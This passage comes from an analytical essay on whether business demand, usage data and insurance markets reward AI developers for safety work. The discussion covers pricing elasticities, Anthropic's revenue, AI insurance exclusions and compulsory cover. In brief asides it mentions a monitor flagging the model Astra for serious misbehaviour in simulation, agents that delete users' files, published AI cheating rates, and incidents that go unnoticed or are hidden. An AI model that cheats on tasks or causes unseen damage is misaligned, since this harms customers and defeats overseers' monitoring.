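Business purchases depend partly on individual users' tastes, so flattery may influence them even though businesses lose money when a chatbot praises a bad plan. Many of the information officers Wang and colleagues interviewed had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it. Buyers also used public rankings as a first filter, including LM Arena, which ranks models by having visitors vote for the answer they prefer.

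### The missing experiment

Policy researchers disagree about how much to expect from business customers. *AI Governance through Markets* argues that companies can reward safer AI through their purchasing rules and by checking suppliers before they sign contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is less sure how much this demand will achieve. It describes legal requirements for audits as a hedge against weak market forces, but warns that they could burden innovators without improving safety enough to justify the burden. The surveys and experiments above can't settle this, because none of them had business buyers choose between more capability and a lower risk of disaster.

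An experiment could do so by asking people who approve AI purchases for their companies to choose repeatedly between two agents. The features below would vary at random, and all the numbers are examples.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Share of the company's own test tasks the agent completes | 60%, 75% or 90% |
| Errors the company would notice | 1 in 50 tasks or 1 in 100 |
| Certified yearly chance of a severe incident | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 |
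| Cost of such an incident | $5 million or $50 million |
| Who would bear that cost | The buyer or strangers |
| Yearly price | $200,000, $250,000 or $300,000 |

Participants' answers can be compared with the expected savings. For a $50 million incident, the safer agent reduces the expected loss from $50,000 a year to $5,000, so a buyer who would bear the whole cost should pay up to about $45,000 a year extra for it, or even more if such a loss could ruin the company. If participants paid roughly that to protect themselves but almost nothing to protect strangers, the market would reward developers only for reducing the tail risk that falls on customers.

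People handle tiny probabilities badly, so the design needs a second case as a check. If an incident costs $5 million, the safer agent is worth only $4,500 a year. Participants who offered the same amount in both cases would be paying for the reassurance of having a certificate, regardless of what it certified.

Comparing the three values for completed tasks would test whether demand for capability levels off. Suppose buyers would pay 20% more when the share of completed tasks rises from 60% to 75%, but only 5% more when it rises from 75% to 90%. The first step increases capability by 25% and the second by 20%, so each 1% of extra capability would add about 0.8% to the price at first and 0.25% later. In Trammell's model, the developer keeps part of a safety gain only if the effect of capability on price falls in this way.

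A last question would measure how much of the safety gain customers use up themselves. The researchers would tell a random half of the participants that a new safeguard had halved the agent's risk per hour, then ask everyone how long they would let it work between checks. If those told about the safeguard answered two hours and the rest answered one, customers would be using up the whole improvement, as in the imaginary case of the agent with one-hour sessions.

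It is harder to give the choices real consequences. The researchers could buy a year's contract for one in every 50 participants, on terms matching one of that person's choices. But they couldn't honestly promise a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, because nobody can yet measure that for a real model. The part of the study with real contracts would have to use two real versions of an agent, one with an extra safeguard that sometimes blocks legitimate work, and provide an outside tester's results for both.

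A study should also recruit the people who actually make these decisions, because members of the public spending imaginary money don't face the same incentives. A manager who buys the less capable agent will hear complaints within a week, while one who buys the riskier agent will probably never have to explain the choice and may have changed jobs by the time anything goes wrong.

AI developers could run a simpler version on their own customers. They could switch on an extra safeguard for a random half of business accounts, tell those customers what it prevents and how much it slows the agent down, and let them turn it off. The share who kept it on, and any difference in renewals between the two halves, would show how much slowdown customers will accept for protection they can't see working.

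## Market data: what business customers pay for

Sales records show what companies bought, which can differ from what they say in surveys. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models through one account, and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes.

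OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and they recently used nearly half of their tokens for programming. Azure probably has more large, established customers, but its records end in June 2025 and cover few widely used models besides OpenAI's. Two of the study's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and a third has a position at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic.

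### Paying more for the same score

Some developers publish their models so that anyone can run them. On OpenRouter, these open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and similar skills. Many customers still choose closed models, and open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025, down from 45% in August.

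Closed models must offer something the index doesn't measure. Reliability is an obvious candidate, but Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may distrust open models because of their brand, data handling or weaker customer support.

The price gap also reflects who can sell each kind of model. Any company with enough chips can offer an open model, and some open models have more than 20 competing hosts, which pushes their prices towards the cost of running them. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model. The higher price gives developers of closed models something to lose if customers stop trusting them, which Klein and Leffler's account of reputation requires. But we can't tell from the price which failures would make customers leave.

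### Two very different estimates of price sensitivity

Suppose a safeguard makes a model more expensive to run and the developer raises the model's price to cover the cost. How many sales the developer loses depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by 1%. Two studies of OpenRouter give very different estimates of this elasticity.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about 1.1, so a seller that cuts its price by 10% gains about 12% more usage. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI* (2025) and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06.

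The studies compare different things. Aubakirova and colleagues fitted a single line to all the models on the platform. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and sells 100 billion tokens a day, while a better one costs $2 and sells 95 billion. A line through those two points suggests that price hardly matters, but if the better model also cost $1, it might sell 190 billion.

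Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts that sold the same open model on the same day. Their own results show how much the method matters. When they compared different open models, the elasticity was 0.55. It rose to 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts. (Some customers let OpenRouter's software choose the host, so part of this sensitivity belongs to a program that looks for low prices.)

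The higher elasticity, 1.1, is the better estimate of how price affects sales, but it is weak evidence of how much customers value safety. Two hosts of the same model sell the same behaviour, so a customer who switches to the cheaper one loses none of the model's safety training. For a closed model, a 10% price rise would reduce usage by about 10% at an elasticity of 1.1, and by less than 1% at 0.06. Narrowing that range would require data on closed models, whose prices rarely change.

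The working paper describes its estimates as preliminary. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses data only from OpenRouter. Its abstract repeats the findings on open models and on turnover among the leading models but omits the elasticity estimate.

### Do expensive models sell because they are reliable?

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token on OpenRouter as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used it about 55% more. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign of a "preference for quality and reliability". They inferred Claude's reliability from customers' willingness to pay for it. They couldn't check whether it made fewer mistakes, because their data cover the time, length and cost of each request but not the text.

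Legal work is one test of this inference, because a lawyer who cites an invented case can lose a client. If customers pay for reliability, they should use expensive models for legal work, but both studies found it among the cheapest uses. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $0.16 per million tokens sent for legal work, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results).

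Health and finance fit the inference better. Aubakirova and colleagues found that both fields used costly models, which they attributed to a need for accuracy. None of this is strong evidence, because OpenRouter sorts only a small sample of requests by subject, and law firms with sensitive work may buy from a specialist instead.

There are at least four other reasons why customers might pay more for a model like Claude.

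The first is coding ability. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's usage on OpenRouter. Programmers there mostly preferred Anthropic's models until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model that soon took the lead. Its speed and price are enough to explain the change, though it may also have been very reliable.

Customers may also stay with a model because switching is hard. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software and compliance systems that they won't leave it for a better rival model. Difficulty switching can't fully explain why customers pay for expensive models, because these also sell well on OpenRouter, where switching is easy.

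Brand could matter as well, since a manager may find it easier to defend buying from a famous company. Some customers may also keep using what they know. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 on OpenRouter in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had found the first model that could do their particular job, but habit would produce the same pattern.

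These explanations predict different things, so better data could separate them.

| Why customers might pay more | What better data would show |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Customers spend more after an update cuts their errors, even if the model can't do harder tasks |
| Coding ability | The extra price disappears for work other than programming |
| Difficulty of leaving | New customers choose a better or cheaper rival while old ones stay |
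| Brand | The extra price disappears when buyers don't know who made the model |
| Habit | Customers keep an old version when the same developer offers a better one at the same price |

Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 provides some evidence on habit. Usage of the model's predecessor fell almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of other companies' models barely changed. Those customers weren't attached to the old version, but they stayed with Anthropic, which fits any of the other four explanations.

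Developers sometimes put unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared there as "Optimus Alpha", and it was free to use under that name. If customers had been paying for it, the change in demand when OpenAI revealed that it had made the model would have shown roughly what its brand was worth.

### Failure rates beside sales

Testing the reliability explanation directly requires failure rates and sales for the same products. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far, using records from AI Ping, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models. In late 2025, some hosts handled more than a million requests and responded too slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them. Other hosts had less traffic, and almost 5% of their responses were too slow.

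Customers may have chosen the more dependable hosts, or large hosts may be able to afford spare capacity. AI Ping's software also directs some of the traffic, and 77.1% of its default settings prioritize performance over cost. Several of the paper's authors work for the company behind AI Ping, and they didn't publish the cut-off for a slow response.

Slow responses are among the easiest failures to notice. Li and colleagues also recorded hosts that reported success but returned nothing, which is harder to spot. But their study covers faults in the service, and a host with no such faults could still supply a model that deletes its users' files.

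Outsiders could compare models' usage figures with their results on public tests of misbehaviour, such as the cheating rates that the security company Gray Swan publishes. But this would cover only a few dozen major models, which also differ in many other ways.

Developers could measure how misbehaviour affects spending much better with their own records, because they know what each customer spends and some monitor what their agents do. If customers met serious misbehaviour as often as OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for it in simulation, about 12% of companies running 200 tasks a month would have an incident each month. A developer with 100,000 such customers could compare later spending by the roughly 12,000 that had an incident with spending by the roughly 88,000 similar companies that didn't.

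The developer would also have to record whether each customer noticed the incident. If only those who noticed cut their spending, the developer would earn as much by hiding an incident as by preventing it.

### Anthropic's rise

Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) compares them with figures from other sources.

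One of those sources is the 2026 executive survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. It found OpenAI's models in regular use at 78% of companies and Anthropic's at 44%. So each investor published the measure on which the company it backs leads. They could both be right, because Menlo estimated spending and Andreessen Horowitz counted companies using the models. For both to be right, Anthropic would need to have fewer customers who each spend more. Its coding business could explain that, since coding agents use a lot of tokens and Menlo estimates that Anthropic takes 54% of what businesses spend on AI for coding.

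Menlo estimates that businesses spent a total of $1.7 billion on generative AI in 2023 and $37 billion in 2025, so OpenAI's sales to businesses still grew.

Anthropic has grown much further since then. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the middle of the year, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) called it the clear leader in selling AI to businesses and gave the credit to Claude Code. (Costa warns against comparing its revenue directly with other developers', because Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay when they buy through a cloud company.)

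The optimistic view would predict market shares something like these, since Anthropic sells itself partly on safety. But market shares can't show whether customers were paying for safety or for Anthropic's coding tool, which many programmers consider the best.

### What new releases earn

Leading models don't lead for long. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its usage, and none of them existed in February of that year. Anthropic, Google and xAI were each the most popular developer for part of 2025.

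Anthropic's revenue also depends on recent models. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus (an S-1), which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models released in the previous six months.

This is a strong reason to release often. If a new version would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, holding it back for one more month of safety testing would cost about $570 million in sales at the third-quarter rate.

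Still, the 80% overstates how much customers will pay for something new. When customers replace one version of Claude with the next, their spending moves to the new version even if the total stays the same. Fast growth also raises the new models' share. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter to $11.6 billion, which implies about $4.8 billion in the first. If customers had kept spending $4.8 billion a quarter on the old models and spent only the additional money on new ones, the new models would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue.

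Customers who care about safety would also buy a new model if it were safer. A new version usually changes a model's abilities, errors and safeguards together, and customers can't buy one change without the others. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour less than half as often as it flagged Astra's predecessor, so even a buyer with no interest in greater capability had a reason to upgrade.

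Frequent releases make it harder for customers to learn which models are safe. A company that runs 200 tasks a month and sees no failures for six months can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 400, and by then it will probably be moving to a newer model and have to start testing again.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, partly because a larger company finds it harder to keep growing at the same rate. But the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, which accounts for less than half of that drop.

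In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, attributes the slowdown mainly to better competition. Mowshowitz says customers disliked three recent versions of Anthropic's Opus model and found OpenAI's Astra impressive. But Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model and a possible seasonal dip.

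If Mowshowitz is right, customers respond to small differences between leading models within months. That would pressure any developer that falls behind to release its next model sooner. But "better" here means better in practice, which includes making fewer mistakes, so some of those customers may have left Opus because it was less reliable.

### Has demand for capability levelled off?

OpenRouter's records give some idea of whether demand for capability is levelling off. In Trammell's model, that is the condition for a developer to keep part of a safety gain.

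Most customers don't use the most capable models. In December 2025, the best model scored above 70 on the Intelligence Index, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 60 or less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the best models aren't worth their higher price.

How much capability customers want depends heavily on the task. Weighted by usage, the average score was 51 for programming and 47 for science, but only 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Programmers moved to new models quickly, while people using AI for trivia or marketing often stayed with older ones.

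It is harder to tell whether the share of usage below the frontier is growing. The score of the median token rose from 30 to 44 during 2025, so customers were moving to better models, but the best models were improving too. Demirer and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the median and the best models but don't say whether it widened. The share would also be a confusing measure, because it jumps whenever someone releases a better model, even if customers keep using the same models as before.

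The price of a given level of capability fell steeply, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant while the models they used improved. On average, then, customers took the savings as extra capability, when they could have kept the same models and paid much less per token. Some of this may come from a shift towards programming, which needs better models, so average capability could rise even if demand for it within each kind of work had levelled off.

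Prices also give a rough indication, in the terms of Trammell's model, of whether demand is levelling off. Across 152 models, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. At a score of 30, a 1% improvement is 0.3 points, which corresponds to a price about 1.2% higher. At 60, it is 0.6 points, which corresponds to about 2.4%. The percentage doubles between these two scores, whereas it would fall if demand were levelling off.

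This calculation has several limitations. Better models usually cost more to run, so their higher prices partly reflect higher costs. The calculation covers only price, but a developer's revenue also depends on how much it sells. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a point on the index may not be worth the same at 20 as at 60.

Token share is also an imperfect guide to revenue. If the most capable models handled only 10% of tokens but cost ten times as much per token as the rest, they would bring in more than half of all revenue. A developer could therefore have a strong reason to push capability further even if 90% of tokens went to customers who were already satisfied.

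These usage records end in 2025, before the current models came out. Anthropic's results suggest that many business customers were still willing to pay for better models in 2026. To get a clearer answer, researchers could follow the same customers on the same kind of work as new models appear, and record how much more they pay for each improvement.

Customers have mostly chosen cheap models where demand seems to have levelled off. For translation, for example, they pay an average of $0.17 per million tokens sent. A developer has little reason to build a riskier model for these customers, as Trammell's model predicts. But at that price, the developer also has little money to spend on safeguards customers can't see, and would lose little revenue if they left.

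## Insurance contracts: whether safer AI gets cheaper cover

Insurers have a reason to care about failures that customers never see, because they pay for some of them. An insurer sees claims from many businesses, so it can learn about failures that a single business might meet once in a decade. If insurers charge less for safer AI, developers could profit from safety gains that their customers don't notice.

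### How a premium can reward hidden safety

An insurer starts by estimating the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. It adds a margin for expenses and profit, then looks for signs of which businesses are more likely to claim. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe how insurers selling other kinds of insurance question applicants at length, review product designs and send engineers to inspect landfills. They say insurers often take 20% off the premium for a car with a Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find it after a theft. An insurer that can tell careful customers from careless ones can offer the careful ones a lower price and still make money, so competition encourages insurers to check.

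Suppose a business uses an AI agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so an insurer that adds a 50% margin charges a premium of $150,000. The developer then releases a version that fails half as often, and an auditor who has seen the records of many users certifies the improvement, so the premium falls to $75,000. The business should be willing to pay up to $75,000 a year more for the safer version, even if it has never seen the agent fail.

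A developer can also insure itself, but it would have to weigh any saving on premiums against the rewards of speed. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the figure. Suppose a developer has that much cover, and its insurer sees a 5% chance each year of paying out all of it. With the same 50% margin, the annual premium is $22.5 million. If a new safety method halved the risk, the developer could cancel the improvement by skipping a month of testing to release its next model sooner.

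At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, a new model that raises revenue by 10% brings in about $570 million extra for each month earlier it comes out.

| | Keep the safety gain | Release a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full claim | 2.5% | 5% |
| Yearly premium | $11.25 million | $22.5 million |
| Extra sales | None | $570 million |

The extra sales are about 50 times the saving. Even if the developer kept only a tenth of them as profit, it would earn more by releasing early than it would save on insurance. The saving would recur every year, but so would the chance to release another model early. The developer would need about $15 billion of cover for the saving to equal the extra sales.

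### What a premium does to the next safety gain

A premium can make a developer safer without making it keep more of each new safety gain. In Trammell's model, P is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. Suppose customers pay only for capability, and the developer pays a premium equal to the chance of a catastrophe times L, the damage that its policy covers. The developer then makes

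P × C − (1 − P) × L = P × (C + L) − L

as large as possible. A fixed L has the same effect as a fixed payment from customers for avoiding trouble, so P still falls as S grows. The result changes if the damage grows with capability. In each row below, S rises from 2 to 6.

| Damage the policy covers | P, before and after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (L = 1) | 0.61, then 0.43 | −72% |
| Grows in proportion to capability (L = C) | 0.73, then 0.73 | 0% |
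| Grows with the square of capability (L = C²) | 0.73, then 0.82 | 52% |

In the last row, tripling capability triples revenue but makes the insured damage nine times as large, so the developer becomes more cautious as its systems become more powerful. The damage AI can do might grow that fast, but policies have a maximum payout. Once the likely damage exceeds that maximum, L stops growing and the first row applies.

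### Leaving AI out of the policy

In 2026, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI instead of pricing it. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wording that appears in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. In January, it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business that injures someone, damages property or commits wrongs such as libel (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). One removes cover for all of these harms if they arise out of generative AI, another removes it only for libel and similar wrongs, and the third removes it only for injuries and damage caused by the business's products or finished work.

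The wording is broad, because "generative AI" here means any trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for several specialist kinds of liability cover, including policies for professional mistakes and for company directors. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls it the first "absolute" AI exclusion. According to *The coverage gap*, it would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if a product merely contains AI.

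An exclusion like this applies equally to careful and careless users of AI. A business that switches to an agent that fails half as often still has no cover for AI.

It is harder to say how many policies now contain such clauses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. But insurers might not use approved clauses right away. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to implement its exclusions immediately. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who studied insurers' filings for the RAND Corporation, had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording.

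Most insurers' policies were found not to mention AI. A business with such a policy may be covered, but it might have to go to court to find out. Broad AI exclusions can cause disputes too. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for something more nuanced (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

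A policy that doesn't mention AI may be worse for safety than one that excludes it. If a policy covers AI losses by accident, its price doesn't depend on how safe the AI is, and the business has less reason to care about safety because the insurer may pay. An exclusion at least returns the loss to the business, but the business can't see rare failures, which an insurer might have learned to count.

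### The insurers that do price AI

A smaller group of insurers sells cover for AI and tries to judge how safe each system is. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes its main product as a performance warranty, which pays if a model's accuracy drops below an agreed level or its output is discriminatory. Armilla, which sells AI policies through the Lloyd's market in London, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Most of these policies are small for a large developer. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports maximum payouts of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand.

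The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An agent's supplier has to pass an audit and technical tests, and insurers can use the results to decide what to charge. This is close to what the optimistic view depends on, because the tests can cover failures that ordinary customers wouldn't find.

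AIUC also expects certificates to help sell AI. Trout writes on the company's behalf in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it helps policyholders become more secure and turn that security into "customer adoption". That would reward the safety work, but the extra sales would offset some of the safety gain unless the new customers were previously using something less safe.

The best evidence that safer AI gets cheaper cover would be two quotes for the same business, one before and one after a measured improvement in its AI. The range of premiums can't show this, since a hospital buying $50 million of cover would pay more than a small shop however safe the hospital's chatbot was. The price of a performance warranty mainly reflects visible failures, such as a loss of accuracy, which a customer may well notice without an insurer's help.

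### Who buys the cover

Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI or build products on it. Munich Re also insures developers, but the largest developers need far more cover than a specialist policy provides. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (2025) that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that supply models. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

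AI companies have therefore considered insuring themselves, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes. A developer that covers losses with its own money has a reason to avoid them, but no insurer audits its safety work or charges it more when it gets careless.

A customer's policy can still put some pressure on the developer, but only if the insurer knows which model the customer uses and how often that model causes claims, and sets the premium accordingly. A safer model would then be cheaper to insure, so its developer could charge more for it, as in Tsoy's model of the supply chain. But developers replace their models every few months, so the insurer would often be setting premiums for a new model based on its predecessor's record.

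Developers sometimes take on customers' risks directly. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such promises give the developer a stronger reason to prevent those losses, even without an insurer.

### What the loss records contain

An insurer that wants to reward safety needs to know what goes wrong and how much it costs. In a study for RAND, Romanosky and Robinson examined two databases, one of 713 public incidents involving generative AI and one of 249 lawsuits. Hinton reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, and that 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training models improperly.

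Neither of these large groups is much help in estimating how often a business's own agent does damage. Someone who makes a deepfake usually harms strangers on purpose, and the ordinary business customer has nothing to do with it. A developer could lose a copyright case over a reliable model, so a discount for avoiding such cases would reward careful sourcing of books rather than safer behaviour. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses using AI "barely register" in the data so far.

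That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of every other kind. Even if all of them were relevant, an insurer would also need to know how many businesses were using AI without trouble. A hundred failures among 10,000 users would justify a premium 100 times higher than the same number among a million. Businesses also have good reasons to hide failures, and RAND cautions that the incidents listed in the databases aren't fully confirmed.

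The record also goes out of date quickly. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) cites research by the broker WTW showing that AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so they more than doubled in two years. AI use was growing too, so this doesn't show that each system became more dangerous, but an insurer still relying on the 2022 figures in 2024 would have charged far too little.

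### Why tail risk is the hardest part

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If one house burns down, premiums from the other houses pay for it. AI failures may not be independent, because thousands of businesses can depend on the same model. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the reinsurance broker's concern that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. Hinton lists other ways that many losses could occur together, including an attack that works on many AI systems and a court ruling that suddenly makes a common practice unlawful.

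Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will very rarely get more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough to pay them. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use one model, and that there is a 1% chance of a flaw that hits them all. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion available in case the flaw appears. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premiums look like this:

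| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money the insurer needs available | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Premium for each business | $110,000 | $600,000 |
| Premium if the chance of failure halves | About $56,000 | $550,000 |

Halving the risk cuts the premium by about half if failures are independent, but by only 8% if they share a cause, because the insurer still needs the $10 billion, however unlikely it is to pay it out. So even an insurer that measured tail risk perfectly might offer only a small discount for reducing it.

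Anthropic's share prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company also doubts whether insurers have the expertise. Companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it fits what brokers were saying, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate how hard the company is to insure.

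Developers have little reason to buy enough cover for a catastrophe, even if someone offers it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. A policy for the full damage would cost at least $1 billion a year, and most of that would pay to protect other people.

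### Have insurers made anything safer?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas, because they have better information and lose money if they get it wrong. Their strongest case is workplace injury insurance, which US employers generally have to buy. Insurers raise an employer's premium after injuries, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, gives older examples. Fire insurers encouraged people to build with brick, and property insurers paid for the development of safety standards for electrical equipment.

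Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that enthusiasts expect far too much from insurance. People with insurance tend to take less care, a problem called moral hazard, and most of what insurers do is limit the harm from that. An uninsured business that expects to lose $100,000 a year saves $50,000 by halving its risk, but it saves nothing if it has a policy at a flat price. A discount that tracks the risk exactly restores the $50,000 saving, leaving aside the insurer's margin, so the business has only the incentive it had without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and deny that it amounts to regulation.

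Their argument is strongest when a business understands its risks and can pay for its own losses. With AI, a single customer can't measure rare failures, and a developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Insurance could therefore be better than no insurance, but only if insurers can measure the risk themselves and are willing to cover it. So far they have mostly done neither for catastrophic AI failures.

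Cyber insurance is the closest test, and its early record supports the doubters. According to Lyons, insurers found about 20 years ago that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies, much as they are now doing with AI. But they had little history to go on, and according to Semafor they suffered massive losses in the 2010s. In 2021, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than its supporters had hoped. Insurers often asked few questions, and because they were competing for customers, they found it hard to insist on costly precautions.

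After a surge in ransomware attacks, insurers raised prices and often refused to cover businesses that lacked backups or let staff log in with only a password. This almost certainly made some businesses improve their security, but many uninsured businesses were doing the same, so it is hard to tell how many attacks the insurers prevented. Insurers also acted only after paying many claims. They could learn about everyday AI failures in the same way, but the first large claim from a catastrophe may come too late for them to help prevent it.

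### Compulsory and pooled cover

Governments can require companies to buy cover that they wouldn't otherwise buy. The main precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operators of large US reactors must buy private liability insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The Act also caps the industry's liability at about that amount.

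Pooling gives each nuclear operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, and the operators' shared property insurer takes its ratings into account when setting premiums. The accident, public fear and a strict federal regulator also pushed operators to improve safety, so the change can't be credited to insurance alone.

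LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, under which a company must pay even if it wasn't careless. Liability matters because an insurer has no reason to price damage that its policyholder doesn't have to pay for. Allen proposes four policies, including a database of AI incidents and a government backstop like Price-Anderson, introduced in stages. AI Frontiers describes another possible source of money, catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens.

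Compulsory cover would help more the larger it was. The developer worth $100 billion, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, saves an expected $50 million a year by halving that chance. If the law required it to buy $10 billion of cover at a fair price, the saving would rise to only $55 million, because the disaster would still bankrupt it. With cover for the full $1 trillion, the saving would be $500 million, as much as society gains. No insurer could sell that policy, and a government that provided it free would remove the saving.

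A pool of AI developers would also work differently from a pool of power companies. The owners of about a hundred reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, and they mostly don't compete for the same customers. If five AI developers shared losses equally, each would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, so it would have less reason to be careful unless the others could inspect it. The others would have a strong reason to inspect, but few developers would want to show a rival an unreleased model.

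Compulsory cover would let insurers block a model's release, which a voluntary discount can't do. In the earlier example, the developer gave up an $11.25 million saving to gain $570 million in sales. If it couldn't legally release a model without insurance, an insurer could refuse cover until the developer finished the month of testing, and all of those sales would depend on the insurer's approval. As with any fixed standard, though, the insurer would have to keep making its test harder as safety methods improved, and a competing insurer could win the developer's business by asking for less.

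## Laws, audits and public tests: whether safety can be made visible

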